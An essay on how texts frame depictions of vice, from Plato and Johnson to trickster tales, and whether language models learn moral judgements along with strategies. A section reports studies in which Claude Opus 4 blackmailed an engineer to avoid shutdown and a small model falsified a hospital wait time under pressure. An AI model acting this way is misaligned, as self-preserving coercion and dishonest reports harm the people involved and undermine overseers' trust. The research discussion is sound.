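# Moral Framing Around Depictions of Vice, and What Language Models Learn From It

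## What moral framing is, and why it matters for language models

Moral framing is the way a text conveys a judgement of the conduct it describes. Novels, newspapers, sermons and court reports are full of lying, betrayal and manipulation, and much of this writing also conveys a judgement of that conduct, either outright or through the way events turn out. Critics and philosophers of art have long argued about how works do this. The subject has recently gained practical importance because companies train language models, which are programs that produce text, on enormous collections of human writing. Those collections contain both descriptions of vice and judgements of it, and it is an open question how far a model that learns from the descriptions also learns the judgements.

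Here is a swindle in three sentences, with as little comment as the teller can manage:

> Rudd showed Mrs Tansley a letter from the bank, which he had typed himself that morning. She read it twice and wrote him a cheque for nine hundred pounds. He caught the 4.15 to Leeds.

A narrator who disapproves might add:

> It was a wicked thing to do to a woman who had trusted him with her door key, and Rudd knew it.

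Another teller might avoid such words and leave the judging to the plot:

> Two constables met the train. Rudd got six years, and Mrs Tansley got her money back.

And an admirer might go on like this:

> It was lovely work. He had put a spelling mistake in the second line, because real clerks make them and nobody suspects a forger of carelessness.

All four versions are *depictions of vice*, passages that show or describe deceit, betrayal, manipulation or similar wrongdoing, however it is presented. They differ in their *moral frame*, which is everything in a text that guides the reader's judgement of the conduct. The sentence about wickedness is *condemnation*, an expressed judgement by a narrator, character or author that the conduct is wrong. The constables provide *narrative punishment*, a plot outcome in which the wrongdoer suffers for what they did (critics call it poetic justice when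 the penalty fits). The admirer also supplies a frame, but an approving one. A reader would learn most about forging a letter from the admirer's version.

The philosopher Berys Gaut holds that a work is worse as art to the extent that it manifests a reprehensible attitude, a position set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Criticism of Art*. He distinguishes describing something from endorsing it, because otherwise his view would fault any work that describes a villain. A lecture outline of the argument, *Gaut, The Ethical Criticism of Art*, gives Satan as an example of description alone and Sade's *Juliette* as an example of both. Sade's novel represents sexual torture and also invites the reader to enjoy it. On this account, the attitude shows in the responses a work invites. A novel may condemn the sexual conduct it describes while dwelling on it in a way that titillates,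 so a single statement of condemnation does not settle the moral framing of the whole book.

The bare report contains no word of blame, yet few readers would come away thinking well of Rudd. Vocabulary can convey some of this disapproval. *Thick Ethical Concepts* (Vayrynen, 2016) surveys concepts such as *cruel* and *selfish*, which both describe and evaluate, and the long dispute over how the two parts are related. If the passage had said that Rudd "forged" the letter or "cheated" Mrs Tansley, the verb would probably have conveyed a judgement. "Typed himself" mostly avoids this, so most of the judgement is left to readers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Noël Carroll thinks it vastly improbable that any substantial story about human affairs could work without readers using their moral powers to fill in what the page omits. If he is right, much of the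 disapproval comes from readers and isn't in the text. A language model trained on the text can learn that disapproval only from other writing where a reader has recorded it, such as a review.

### How a language model learns from text

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It trains by *next-token prediction*, which means using the text so far to assign a probability to every token that might follow. The goal is to give a high probability to the token that actually comes next. The introductory essay *LLMs roleplay characters* uses the example of a moisturiser review, in which a reader can easily predict that "day" follows "the difference is night and". The model makes a prediction at each position in a document, the training loss measures how poor these predictions are, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal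 settings to improve them. Nobody labels the passages as admirable or shameful. If a document says that Rudd's letter was lovely work, "lovely" is the right answer at that position.

*Pretraining* is the first and largest round of this, on a broad collection of mostly human text. It produces a *base model*, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting text well takes a good deal of understanding, since continuing a worked multiplication correctly requires some grasp of how multiplication works, and continuing a story requires keeping track of what its characters want. Their story example involves a small betrayal. Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a senior post, unaware that he has been seeking it himself, and in a Claude base model's continuation David gives her a lukewarm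 reference. This fits the situation, but the passage contains little moral framing beyond the word "dilemma", which implies that David owed Linda something.

*Conditioning* is the effect of the text already in a model's context on what the model produces next. A model is more likely to continue the Rudd passage with disapproval if it appears under the heading of a prison chaplain's address, and with admiration if it appears in a list of the century's cleverest cons. Conditioning alone can produce a rudimentary assistant. Marks and colleagues describe a prompt of fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant behaves helpfully, which makes a helpful reply the most probable continuation.

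*Fine-tuning* changes the model itself by continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of text, such as conversations in which the assistant answers well. The assistants people use have gone through several rounds of fine-tuning, often along with training that rewards good answers. All training after pretraining is usually called post-training. Marks and colleagues compare the base model to an author who can write many characters, and they describe post-training as selecting and refining one of them, the assistant.

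### The hopeful argument

What a model writes about Rudd matters less than what it does with an email account of its own, and companies now give models such accounts, along with other tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested this with invented scenarios. In one, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, and that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have not done so at all on the same evaluation.

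*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer technical account, traces the blackmail largely to pretraining. The part of Claude 4's post-training meant to teach good conduct had consisted mostly of ordinary chat, in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues think the model, when faced with a situation outside that range, took the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and carried on as an AI in such a story would. If they are right, the content of stories in the training text can affect how a model behaves.

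A controlled experiment points the same way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained models with varying amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly, and extra documents about good behaviour brought a measure of misconduct down from 45% to 9%. The effect shrank in post-training but survived it. What they varied, though, was how much text of each kind the models saw. Whether it helps for a text to describe a *bad* act and call it bad is a further question, and the hopeful argument depends on the answer. It has three premises:

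1. Most depictions of vice in human text carry a moral frame.
2. A model learns the frame along with the strategy.
3. The frame is still active when the model acts.

The first premise needs qualifying, because the admirer of Rudd also supplies a moral frame. The argument works only if most of the frames condemn the conduct they accompany. If they do, a model that has learned how swindles work will also have learned that they are wrong, and this knowledge will affect what it does when a swindle would serve its purpose.

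The Cosmos Institute's essay *Alignment By Default?* states this outlook most fully. It describes human text as "saturated with evaluative structure". An accusation calls for a response, and an excuse accepts a standard while explaining a failure to meet it, so nobody can predict how people talk without learning the standards they hold one another to. The essay also makes the bolder claim that a model may be unable to know these norms without caring about them, because its competence with language consists partly in activating them. In the case of Rudd, the trick works because Mrs Tansley is entitled to believe a letter from her bank, and a writer who did not grasp that entitlement could hardly write the scene, let alone the one in which she finds out.

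The essay makes a narrower claim than its title might suggest, about what a model tends to produce when nobody is steering it. It accepts that people can steer a base model towards unsafe output with little effort, and that models inherit the whole moral range of the people who wrote their training text.

### The rival view

On the rival view, a model can learn the strategy of a swindle separately from the moral judgement of it. Pretraining rewards a model for accurately continuing both swindles and denunciations, but it does not require the denunciations to affect how the model continues the swindles. The judgement usually belongs to a particular voice, that of a narrator, a magistrate or the victim. Rudd's lines in the same book are those of a man obtaining nine hundred pounds, so a model predicts them well by continuing the swindle.

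A further difficulty is that a model that learns the frame perfectly also learns the habit of naming a wrong and doing it anyway. The condemning narrator says that Rudd *knew* the thing was wicked, and fiction and history are full of people who know that an act is wrong and still do it. The blackmail transcripts contain something very similar. In a passage that Kutasov and colleagues print as typical, the model writes that using the affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", weighs this against its primary directive and the high stakes, and proceeds.

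The Cosmos Institute essay fairly states the objection that playing saints and villains equally well does not make an actor a saint. It answers that the actor has at least learned what a saint is like, which gives post-training something to select. That may well be true, but it is a weaker claim than the third premise, because it relies on later training to keep the judgement active.

The rival view, separability, is more modest than two related views. The essay discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Marks and colleagues discuss the "masked shoggoth", a picture in which the network has purposes of its own and only playacts the assistant. Separability requires neither. A model with no purposes could still hold the trick and the verdict on it as two patterns, and produce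 whichever one the context called for.

### What would count against each premise

The premise about human text is the easiest to test in principle, because one can count examples. It would fail if, in a fair sample, a large share of the deceit passed without comment or met with approval. The sample would have to come from the kind of text that models train on, including forum posts and advertising, not just classic novels. Researchers would also have to decide how to classify deceit that is reported without comment. If they counted it as framed because readers disapprove of it, they would be supporting the premise with a judgement that is absent from the training text.

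The clearest evidence against the premise about learning would be a model that could plan a fraud fluently but was no more likely to predict blame after a fraud than after an honest sale. The Cosmos Institute essay gives a broader test of its own position, which would be undermined if base models showed the same tendency towards human behaviour however a prompt was framed.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined 14 models, including base models, for internal signs of five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they found a direction in the model's internal space by averaging its activity over short scenarios involving that concern and subtracting the average for contrasting scenarios. They then fed in Reddit posts that people had already labelled by moral concern. The directions distinguished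 the posts in roughly the same way as the human labels, even in models that had only been pretrained. Pushing a model's activity along one of these directions also shifted its moral answers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models only mimic moral phrasing. But the premise requires that a model which calls up a strategy also calls up the judgement, and the study does not show this. The rival view, that the two are separable, would be difficult to maintain if every attempt to remove the judgement from a model also damaged its grasp of the strategy.

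The premise about action would fail if models judged an act wrong when asked but did it anyway. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that this "knowing-doing gap" widens sharply once models work as autonomous agents.

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) directly measured the gap between what a model judges right and what it does, using 248 scenarios that each put the model under pressure to break a norm. In one, Dana works in a hospital office where the average emergency wait is thirty-eight minutes, and a bonus that funds three jobs, including Dana's, depends on reporting a figure below thirty. The small open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct reliably chose the honest figure when asked in the third person what Dana should do. When told that it *was* Dana, it entered twenty-nine minutes in 20 of 32 runs. In the scenarios that passed the study's screening,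 the model went against its own judgment and took the wrong action about one time in five, which was more often than in matched versions without the pressure.

The comparison is not quite even, because the model could reason in writing before it judged but had to act by giving a single letter. When it reasoned about the stakes before acting, its choices moved back towards its own judgement. The gap between judgement and action also depended on post-training. The study found a gap in Meta's version of Llama 3.1 but detected none in Tulu 3, which the research institute Ai2 built on the same pretrained model.

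## Condemnation, consequences and punishment in stories

Whether most depictions of vice carry a disapproving frame depends on what counts as disapproval. People often confuse three things that can happen in a story. A narrator or character may condemn the act, like the narrator who called Rudd's swindle wicked. The wrongdoer may suffer for it, as Rudd did when the constables met his train. Or Rudd may get away, and the story may follow Mrs Tansley home, where she finds that she can't pay for the coal and tells her sister she has mislaid her purse. Nobody in that version calls Rudd a villain and nothing happens to him, but many readers would probably find it the most damning of the three because it shows the harm.

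Shakespeare's *Richard III* includes condemnation, consequences and punishment. Richard announces in his opening speech that he is "determined to prove a villain", Queen Margaret curses him, the ghosts of his victims visit him on the eve of battle, and Richmond kills him the next day. But he is also the funniest character in the play, and audiences tend to enjoy having him confide in them for at least the first half. So including all three doesn't guarantee that spectators will disapprove throughout.

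Other works separate condemnation, consequences and punishment. By the end of *Othello*, Iago's scheming has left four people dead, Emilia and Othello have denounced him, and Lodovico has made him look at the bodies on the bed. But Iago is still alive, and although the Venetians have arrested him and mean to torture him, the play ends before they do. A researcher who counted only the punishments shown on stage might record nothing more than the wound Othello gives him.

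Milton repeatedly condemns Satan in *Paradise Lost*. After one of Satan's defiant speeches, the narrator adds that he is "vaunting aloud" while in despair, and God later turns him into a serpent just as he expects applause. William Blake still concluded that Milton was "of the Devil's party without knowing it". Satan has the better speeches, and they swayed Blake more than the condemnation did.

In Elizabeth Gaskell's *Mary Barton* (1848), a poor Manchester worker, John Barton, murders a mill owner's son. When Barton sees the father's grief, he condemns himself and begs forgiveness. The father eventually forgives him and holds him as he dies. The literary scholar Angelika Zirker (2016), in *Poetic Justice*, stresses that Gaskell does not present this death as a punishment. Amy Dunne, in Gillian Flynn's *Gone Girl* (2012), doesn't repent. She fakes her own murder so that the police will suspect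 her husband, kills a former boyfriend, and comes home to resume the marriage. Her husband narrates half the book and clearly condemns her, but nobody punishes her.

Comedy shows the reverse, punishment without much of a crime. Fishelov (2016), in *Poetic (In-)Justice in Comedy*, compares two characters in Shakespeare's *Twelfth Night*. Sir Toby Belch lives off the foolish Sir Andrew by encouraging his hope of marrying Toby's rich niece. Toby is beaten near the end of the play, but he also gets married. The steward Malvolio is pompous and deludes himself that his mistress loves him, but he harms nobody. Even so, other characters trick him, lock him in the dark and tell him he is mad. Fishelov argues that this happens because audiences side with the lovers and their friends and want anyone in their way to suffer. A reader judging only by the ending would wrongly conclude that Malvolio had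 behaved worse than Toby.

These differences also affect what a language model could learn. Condemnation states a judgement of the act, so a model has to predict that judgement. Punishment and harm are events, and a model can predict that constables will meet the train without representing the swindle as wrong, much as it might predict rain after a description of dark clouds.

### The demand that vice be marked as vice

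Critics and censors have asked for a moral frame for well over two thousand years, though not always the same one. In the third book of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates complains that poets tell people that "wicked men are often happy" and that injustice pays if nobody detects it. He proposes to forbid such stories and order the poets to tell the opposite, but postpones the ruling until he and his companions have discovered what justice is and whether it benefits the just person. Much of the rest of the *Republic* is about those questions.

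Plato also worried that speaking a villain's part is dangerous, whatever happens to the villain afterwards. When Homer speaks as the priest Chryses, he takes on the priest's voice, and Socrates fears that young people who imitate bad characters in this way will form the habit of being like them. He says they should know about vice and madness but not practise or imitate either.

Aristotle looked at the same endings and asked which made the best tragedy. In the thirteenth chapter of the *Poetics* he rejects the plot in which a bad man rises to happiness, because it arouses neither pity nor fear. He also rejects the plot in which a very bad man falls into misery. That plot may satisfy human feeling, he says, but we pity people who don't deserve their misfortune and fear for people like ourselves, and a very bad man is neither. Some critics of his day ranked the double ending first, in which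 the good do well and the bad do badly, as in the *Odyssey*. Aristotle ranks it second and blames its reputation on "the weakness of the audiences", whose wishes the poets follow. The classicist Malcolm Heath, in *Aristotle on the Best Kind of Tragic Plot*, reads the chapter as a case against people who advocated such plots, which suggests that they had real support.

The phrase "poetical justice" comes from the English critic Thomas Rymer's *The Tragedies of the Last Age*, licensed in 1677 and published in 1678. Rymer thought history was poorly suited to teaching morals, because in it the righteous and the unjust often meet the same end. He said this puzzled the wise and gave atheists an argument against Providence. By his account, the ancient poets concluded that a poet must "see justice exactly administered if he intended to please", so they punished crimes that the law had missed or acquitted.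 In modern usage, poetic justice means that characters receive earthly rewards and punishments in proportion to their virtue or vice. Fishelov objects that strict proportion would abolish tragedy, because we pity a tragic hero for suffering more than he deserves.

Samuel Johnson cared less about how a story ends. In *The Rambler No. 4* (1750), he discusses the new realistic novels, which he thought the young, the ignorant and the idle read as lessons in how to live. He accepts that novelists have to show vice, but says it "should always disgust", so that readers hate its malice and despise its mean tricks. He was alarmed by mixed characters, whose wit or courage makes us forget to mind their faults, and he wanted writers to leave the "splendidly wicked" men of history alone. Punishing a rogue at the end would not have satisfied him if readers had enjoyed the rogue's company until then.

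Johnson also describes the combination of knowledge and restraint that the hopeful argument needs. He wanted fiction to give readers "the Power of counteracting Fraud without the Temptation to practise it". But he observed that knowledge of the world more often makes people cunning than good, so he thought novelists had to take great care over how they presented it.

Seven years later, David Hume argued in *Of the Standard of Taste* that the poem itself is disfigured when its author describes vicious manners without marking them with "the proper characters of blame and disapprobation". Earlier in the essay, he notes that people everywhere seem to agree in praising virtue and blaming vice, but warns that some of this agreement comes from language, because the word *vice* already implies blame. The same warning applies to counting moral words. Disagreement appears in how writers portray particular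 characters. Homer's idea of prudence, as shown in Ulysses, includes a good deal of cunning and fraud.

Two American industries turned the demand into rules. Hollywood's studios adopted the Production Code in 1930 and began to enforce it strictly in 1934. It barred film-makers from letting the audience's sympathy be "thrown to the side of crime, wrongdoing, evil or sin". Comic-book publishers adopted their own code in 1954, at the height of public alarm about juvenile delinquency. Their code was more explicit about how stories should end, requiring that "good shall triumph over evil and the criminal punished for his misdeeds".

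Both codes also restricted how criminal methods could be shown. Films were not to detail how to crack a safe or dynamite a train, and comics were not to explain the particular technique of a crime. The drafters seem to have thought that people could learn a technique from a story and disregard its moral, since otherwise they would have had little need for these clauses.

*The Bad Seed* shows how little a punishment can have to do with the rest of the story. In William March's 1954 novel, a little girl, Rhoda, lies, charms the adults around her and kills a schoolmate over a penmanship medal. At the end her mother is dead and Rhoda is alive and unsuspected. In the 1956 film, made under the Code, her mother gets a confession out of her and tries to kill her with sleeping pills. Rhoda survives and the law never catches her, but lightning strikes her dead.

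### Does a repeated rule mean a broken one?

These complaints are some evidence that writers kept breaking the rule. Plato complained about stories that poets were already telling, and the studios and publishers wrote their codes in response to films and comics that had already upset people. According to the biographical sketch *Thomas Rymer*, Rymer set out to examine the "choicest and most applauded" English tragedies, including *Othello*, which he later called a farce in his *Short View of Tragedy*. If the most applauded plays broke the rule, audiences can't have minded very much.

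John Gay made a joke of this in *The Beggar's Opera* (1728). The Beggar, the piece's fictional author, intends to hang the highwayman Macheath for the sake of "strict poetical justice". A Player objects that an opera must end happily, so the Beggar arranges a reprieve to suit "the taste of the town". Rymer had said that a poet must do justice in order to please, but the Beggar has to abandon justice to please his audience. By 1895 Oscar Wilde could get a laugh from a governess who says that fiction means the good end happily and the bad unhappily.

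Still, complaints are poor evidence of how often stories punish wrongdoing. Critics write about the works that annoy them, and those are mostly famous ones. An obscure melodrama in which the forger goes to prison is unlikely to draw a complaint. Some critics also had a cause to serve. When the clergyman Jeremy Collier accused playwrights of making "lewdness a diversion" in *A Short View of the Immorality and Profaneness of the English Stage* (1698), he was campaigning, and he inferred their intentions from what he took to be the natural effect of their plays. Aristotle even gives evidence that audiences favored punishment, since he says poets wrote double endings, in which the good are rewarded and the bad punished, because the public wanted them. Enforced codes also affect how stories end. Hollywood films from the decades of the Production Code probably punish more wrongdoers than their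 writers would have chosen to.

The critics also applied different rules. *Richard III* gives its villain a fitting death, which should satisfy Rymer, but also gives him most of the wit, which Johnson warned against. The long history of complaint shows that unpunished or attractive villains were common enough in admired works to bother people, but not what proportion of those works had them. Finding the proportion would require counting, as researchers have done with unpunished violence on television.

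### The attitude a work prescribes

Most of these critics assumed that one can tell a work's attitude, which can be difficult when no reliable voice states it. The narrator of Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* (1729) calmly recommends that the Irish poor sell their babies as food, and he never expresses doubt. Readers still take the pamphlet as an attack on people who reason like him.

The critic Wayne Booth gave the standard account of how they do it in *The Rhetoric of Fiction* (1961). He argued that readers form a picture of an *implied author* behind the narrator, a person whose values would explain all the choices in the work. The implied author differs from the narrator, who may be a fool or a liar, and from the real writer, who may have been kinder or nastier than the books suggest. Booth calls a narrator unreliable when the narrator's values or account of events depart from those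 of the implied author. On this account, Swift's pamphlet can condemn its proposer without stating the condemnation.

Berys Gaut's ethicism holds that a reprehensible attitude makes a work worse as art. For Gaut, a work's attitude consists in the responses it *prescribes*, meaning those a reader must have to take the work as intended, such as fear at a thriller or amusement at a farce. Gaut argues that these responses can be merited or unmerited. A thriller that prescribes fear of something that isn't frightening fails as a thriller. If a novel prescribes delight in cruelty, readers have a moral reason not to feel that delight. Gaut concludes that the response is unmerited, so the novel fails by its own standard.

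*In Praise of Immoral Art* (1997), by the philosopher Daniel Jacobson, attacks the last step of this argument. He argues that a reason not to have a feeling need not show that the feeling is mistaken. For example, it may be wrong to laugh at a cruel joke that is very funny, but the moral objection doesn't make the joke any less funny.

I think this objection succeeds against Gaut's inference from moral fault to artistic fault.

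It does not affect the idea that works prescribe attitudes, which is all that a study of moral frames requires. It also explains why a villain can be hard to frame. Iago's use of a dropped handkerchief is ingenious, and a spectator can be right both to admire the skill and to disapprove of the act. Prescribing disapproval therefore does not by itself remove the admiration.

### What readers expect

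If stories leave the judgement to readers, readers' own expectations matter. Binau, Melnick and Abecassis (2019), in *The Importance of Morally Satisfying Endings*, searched Amazon reviews for signs that readers expect a moral ending. They took the first 2,000 reviews of *Gone Girl*, all from 2012, so that the later film could not influence them. For comparison, they collected 14,460 reviews of eight other bestsellers, including novels by Stephen King, John Grisham and Dan Brown. Then they checked which reviews used the word "end" or a form of it.

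Reviewers mentioned the ending in 52.4% of *Gone Girl* reviews and 25.7% of reviews of the comparison novels. Among reviews that didn't mention the ending, *Gone Girl* scored about as well as the comparison novels. After controlling for review length, mentioning the ending was associated with a rating about a quarter of a star higher for the comparison novels and about six-tenths of a star lower for *Gone Girl*. The adjective reviewers used most often near "end" was "great" for the comparison novels and "disappointing" for *Gone Girl*. One reader had hoped for "either justice on Nick's side or the demise of Amy".

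Binau and colleagues conclude that readers expect a moral payoff and resent its absence. Their data fit that conclusion but come from a single novel, *Gone Girl*, whose ending the researchers call abrupt as well as amoral. Among the words most distinctive of its reviews were "anticlimactic" and "flat", which are complaints about craft. To tell whether readers object to the missing moral payoff or to a poorly made ending, researchers would need to study several novels with unpunished schemers and well-made endings.

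Binau and colleagues suggest that the reviewers' complaints were a way of punishing Flynn for not punishing Amy. If so, many of the reviewers were objecting to how the book ends rather than to what Amy did. A model trained on their reviews would learn that readers dislike seeing a schemer win, but it might learn less about why it is wrong to frame one's husband for murder.

Matthew Grizzard of Ohio State University and his colleagues ran an experiment that varied how stories ended. According to Neuroscience News' *Revenge is more enjoyable than forgiveness; at least in stories*, 184 college students read 15 short narratives, which the researchers described as plots for possible television episodes. In one, somebody steals $50 from a co-worker. Depending on the version, the victim then buys the thief a coffee, steals a $50 bottle of whiskey from the thief, or takes the money back and downloads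 pornography onto the thief's work computer. Each student read five stories with a forgiving ending, five with a fitting punishment and five with an excessive one.

More students liked the stories with fitting punishments than those with excessive punishment or forgiveness, and they pressed the "like" or "dislike" button faster for them. When they later rated the stories, they expected those with excessive punishment to be the most enjoyable, and those with forgiveness to be the least enjoyable but the most meaningful or moving. Grizzard takes the quick responses to show that fair retribution is an intuitive standard, and that people have to think harder about other outcomes.

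The forgiving endings differ somewhat from Amy Dunne's, however. In the gentler version of the whiskey story, a victim knows about the theft and responds kindly, which is closer to *Mary Barton*. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a thief whom nobody catches. Readers of a plot summary also know almost nothing about the thief except the theft, so they have no reason to take the thief's side, whereas Gay's audience had spent three acts with Macheath. Fishelov's account of comedy would predict both results, since on that account people want good things for whoever they have come to side with, and readers of a bare summary side with the victim.

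The literary scholar Joseph Carroll and colleagues conducted a larger study of characters, using nineteenth-century British novels. In an online survey, 519 scholars and students of the period rated characters' motives and personalities, reported their own emotional responses, and classed each character as a protagonist, an antagonist or an associate of one or the other. They rated protagonists and their friends as cooperative, and antagonists as bent on dominance and interested only in wealth and rank. The researchers concluded that the novels stigmatise domineering behaviour and encourage readers to share an egalitarian outlook.

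This is the best evidence of the three for a regular pattern in the books themselves, but it is still evidence about readers. The people who reported disliking a character also decided whether to call that character an antagonist, which probably explains some of the agreement between the two judgments. *Perhaps I am not sufficiently evolved*, on the blog The Little Professor, adds that the researchers did not explain how they chose their novels and that the list had few non-realist works. Catholic fiction and radical fiction for working-class readers might have given different results.

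The blog's author also objects to the word "egalitarian", while granting that mainstream Victorian novelists praised self-sacrifice and stigmatised dominance. Many of these novelists were openly horrified by social equality, and their power-hungry characters were often the ones who wanted to make society more equal. A reader who learned right and wrong from such novels would learn to distrust reformers as well as swindlers.

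## Tricksters and con artists whom readers admire

Some of the world's best-loved stories celebrate a liar. Such stories are probably the largest class of counterexamples to the first premise of the hopeful argument, that most depictions of vice come with condemnation. Their moral framing is often admiring.

### Six deceivers and their victims

In Homer's *The Odyssey*, Odysseus tells the Cyclops Polyphemus, who has been eating his men, that his name is Nobody. When Odysseus blinds him, Polyphemus shouts that Nobody is hurting him, so his neighbours leave without helping. When Odysseus reaches his home island, he tells a long, false life story to a young shepherd, who is really the goddess Athena. She smiles, strokes him and calls them both "practised in deceits". He then goes home disguised as a beggar to get close to the men who have been living off his estate and courting his wife, and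 he kills them all.

In the same poem, Homer condemns another schemer, Aegisthus, who took Agamemnon's wife, invited Agamemnon to a feast and killed him there. In the first book, Zeus recalls that the gods had warned Aegisthus, and Athena answers that he deserved his death. Both men used deceit, and the difference is in whom they deceived. Odysseus tricked a cannibal and a houseful of intruders, while Aegisthus tricked a man coming home from a war.

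Anansi, the spider of Akan tradition in southern Ghana and Ivory Coast, often deceives for gain. In one well-known tale he wants the sky god's stories, and the god asks for a python, a leopard and a nest of hornets, among other things, in exchange. Anansi tells the python he needs to settle an argument about its length, and when it stretches out along a branch to be measured, he ties it down. He captures the others with similar tricks, including the leopard, which is much stronger than he is but has done him no harm. The sky god then gives him the stories.

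Reynard the Fox is harder to like. In the English version William Caxton printed in 1481, the lion king sends messengers to bring Reynard to court, and Reynard uses their appetites to trap them. The bear gets stuck in a split log while looking for honey, and the cat runs into a snare while hunting mice. Reynard escapes the gallows by inventing a buried treasure and a plot against the king. He later wins a duel with the wolf by fighting dirty, and ends the book in high favour at court. The courtiers are greedy and gullible enough for much of this to work as satire. Even so, Caxton's prologue tells readers to study the fox's tricks to avoid falling for them, not to use them.

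Enslaved people in the American South told stories about a rabbit. Long Long Time Ago's *Brer Rabbit* describes him as a small, weak animal who constantly outwits the fox, the wolf and the bear, in plots very like Anansi's. The white Georgia newspaperman Joel Chandler Harris published many of these tales in *Uncle Remus* (1880), in which an elderly Black man tells them to a small white boy. In one, Rabbit steals Wolf's fish and denies it so firmly that he offers Wolf his best cow if Wolf really believes he did it. Wolf kills the cow, but Rabbit then shouts that the patrols are coming, meaning the men who policed the movements of enslaved people, and hides the beef while Wolf is in the bushes. Harris thought it obvious why the tellers had picked the weakest animal as their hero, and wrote that "it is not virtue that triumphs, but helplessness."

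The *pícaro*, the hero of the picaresque novel, is a human counterpart to these animals. Right Reading's *This World Makes Trickster* describes him as swept from master to master and living by tricks. In the Spanish novel *Lazarillo de Tormes* (1554), the boy Lázaro serves a blind beggar who starves and beats him. Lázaro drinks the man's wine through a hole in the jug, and finally takes revenge by telling him to take a running jump over a stream, which sends him into a stone pillar. Lázaro ends up as town crier of Toledo, married to a woman the neighbours believe is a priest's mistress. He calls this the height of good fortune, so readers are partly laughing at him.

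Modern con-artist stories tend to feature victims who attract little sympathy. In *The Sting* (1973), two con men take half a million dollars from Doyle Lonnegan, a gangster who had their friend murdered. They build a fake betting shop and let him believe he is cheating it. They get away with the money, and he leaves without realising he was conned. In heist films, the target is often a casino or a bank, so the audience doesn't have to watch an individual victim count what they have left.

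### Tricksters who are also dupes

Scholars call many of these characters *tricksters*, and the anthropologist Paul Radin gave the best-known account of them. His book *The Trickster* (1956) contains a cycle of 49 episodes from the Winnebago, or Ho-Chunk, people. In the preface, quoted in *The Trickster: Social and Psychological Roles*, Radin defines the trickster as one "who dupes others and who is always duped himself". Radin's trickster acts on impulses he can't control, has no values and doesn't know good from evil.

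Some of what he does is horrifying. He persuades a father to lend him two tiny children, who die because he ignores the instructions for feeding them. Later he sends some mothers to look for plums, eats their children while they are away, then lures the mothers into a hole and eats them too. He is also a fool. He swims in the ocean asking one fish after another where the shore is, though he has been swimming alongside it the whole time. A mink cheats him out of his bear meat.

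Most of these humiliations have nothing to do with Trickster's crimes, so they don't support the first premise as narrative punishment would. The father does chase him to the edge of the world over the deaths of the two children, but gives up when Trickster jumps into the sea. Nobody avenges the mothers. Trickster quarrels with the mink over a meal and settles it by feeding the mink something that disgraces him in bed with the chief's daughter. Radin remarks in a note that the cycle never portrays Trickster as malicious, only as good-natured and entertaining.

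Radin's notes also suggest that the cycle may contain unstated disapproval. At the start, a chief gives feasts before going to war, walks out on his guests and sleeps with a woman. Radin explains that a Winnebago host had to leave last, that men setting out for war had to abstain from sex, and that a tribal chief could not go to war at all. Listeners who knew these rules could laugh at the chief for breaking them. A reader without the notes or a Winnebago upbringing would miss most of the judgement.

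Other Winnebago texts include a more open judgement, though not always the expected one. In Hotcak Encyclopedia's *The Baldheaded Warclub Origin Myth*, Trickster is to blame for men's lying and stealing, but he never committed a sin because he had "the foolishness of the innocent". A text about the Peyote religion, reproduced by Sacred Texts, retells the episode in which Trickster eats a talking plant and suffers for it. The speaker draws a lesson unrelated to trickery, comparing him with the Winnebago, who become suspicious of anything that has made one of them unconscious.

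In *Trickster Makes This World*, Lewis Hyde (1998) argues that the trickster starts out as a creature looking for food and grows quick-witted, good at both deceiving others and exposing deceit. If those are two sides of one skill, it makes sense that the same character keeps setting traps and falling into them. Hyde also calls the trickster a boundary-crosser, which lets him include historical figures such as Frederick Douglass. The review in Times Higher Education objects that crossing boundaries doesn't make someone a trickster, and that even Hyde concedes Douglass was "hardly amoral". The objection matters for moral framing because a reader can admire Douglass for escaping slavery with another man's papers without admiring deceit in general.

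### Why audiences side with the cheat

Media psychologists usually start from *affective disposition theory*, which holds that audiences continually judge what characters do, like or dislike them accordingly, and then enjoy seeing the ones they like succeed and the ones they dislike fail. The theory easily explains why audiences enjoy watching Lonnegan lose his money. It explains Reynard's appeal less well, since an audience that judged him by his conduct should want him hanged.

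The psychologist Albert Bandura's idea of *moral disengagement* may help explain why audiences admire these characters. It covers the ways people talk themselves out of objecting to a wrong, whether their own or somebody else's, and the media researcher Arthur Raney suggested that audiences do the same for characters they want to like. A viewer of *The Sting* can excuse the con because Lonnegan has done worse things himself, can afford the loss, and was trying to cheat. The crooks' slang helps too, because "taking a mark" sounds milder than robbing a man. Bandura also lists appealing to a good cause, blaming whoever gave the orders, spreading the blame across a group, and seeing the victim as less than human, which is easy in an animal fable because the victims are animals.

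Krakowiak and Tsay (2011), in *The Role of Moral Disengagement*, had 312 students read a short story about Craig, a man climbing Everest who helps a stranded climber but has also embezzled money. Half the students read that the story was true and half that it was fiction. They then rated how much they liked Craig, how much they enjoyed the story, and how far they agreed with excuses for him, such as that embezzling from a company doesn't really hurt anyone.

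Students who excused Craig more also liked him more, with a standardised coefficient of 0.40, where zero means no relationship. Those who liked him more enjoyed the story more (0.35 for the pleasure of reading it, 0.17 for wanting to think about it). Whether the story was labelled as fiction made no significant difference to how much they excused him, although the researchers had expected readers to be more forgiving of fiction because nobody real gets hurt.

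Only the label was randomly assigned, so the study can't establish that excusing Craig made people like him. Readers who already liked him may have looked for excuses. On scales from 1 to 7, liking for Craig averaged 4.1, close to the midpoint, while agreement with the excuses averaged only 2.3. Many readers apparently tolerated Craig without accepting the excuses for him, much as spectators can with Iago.

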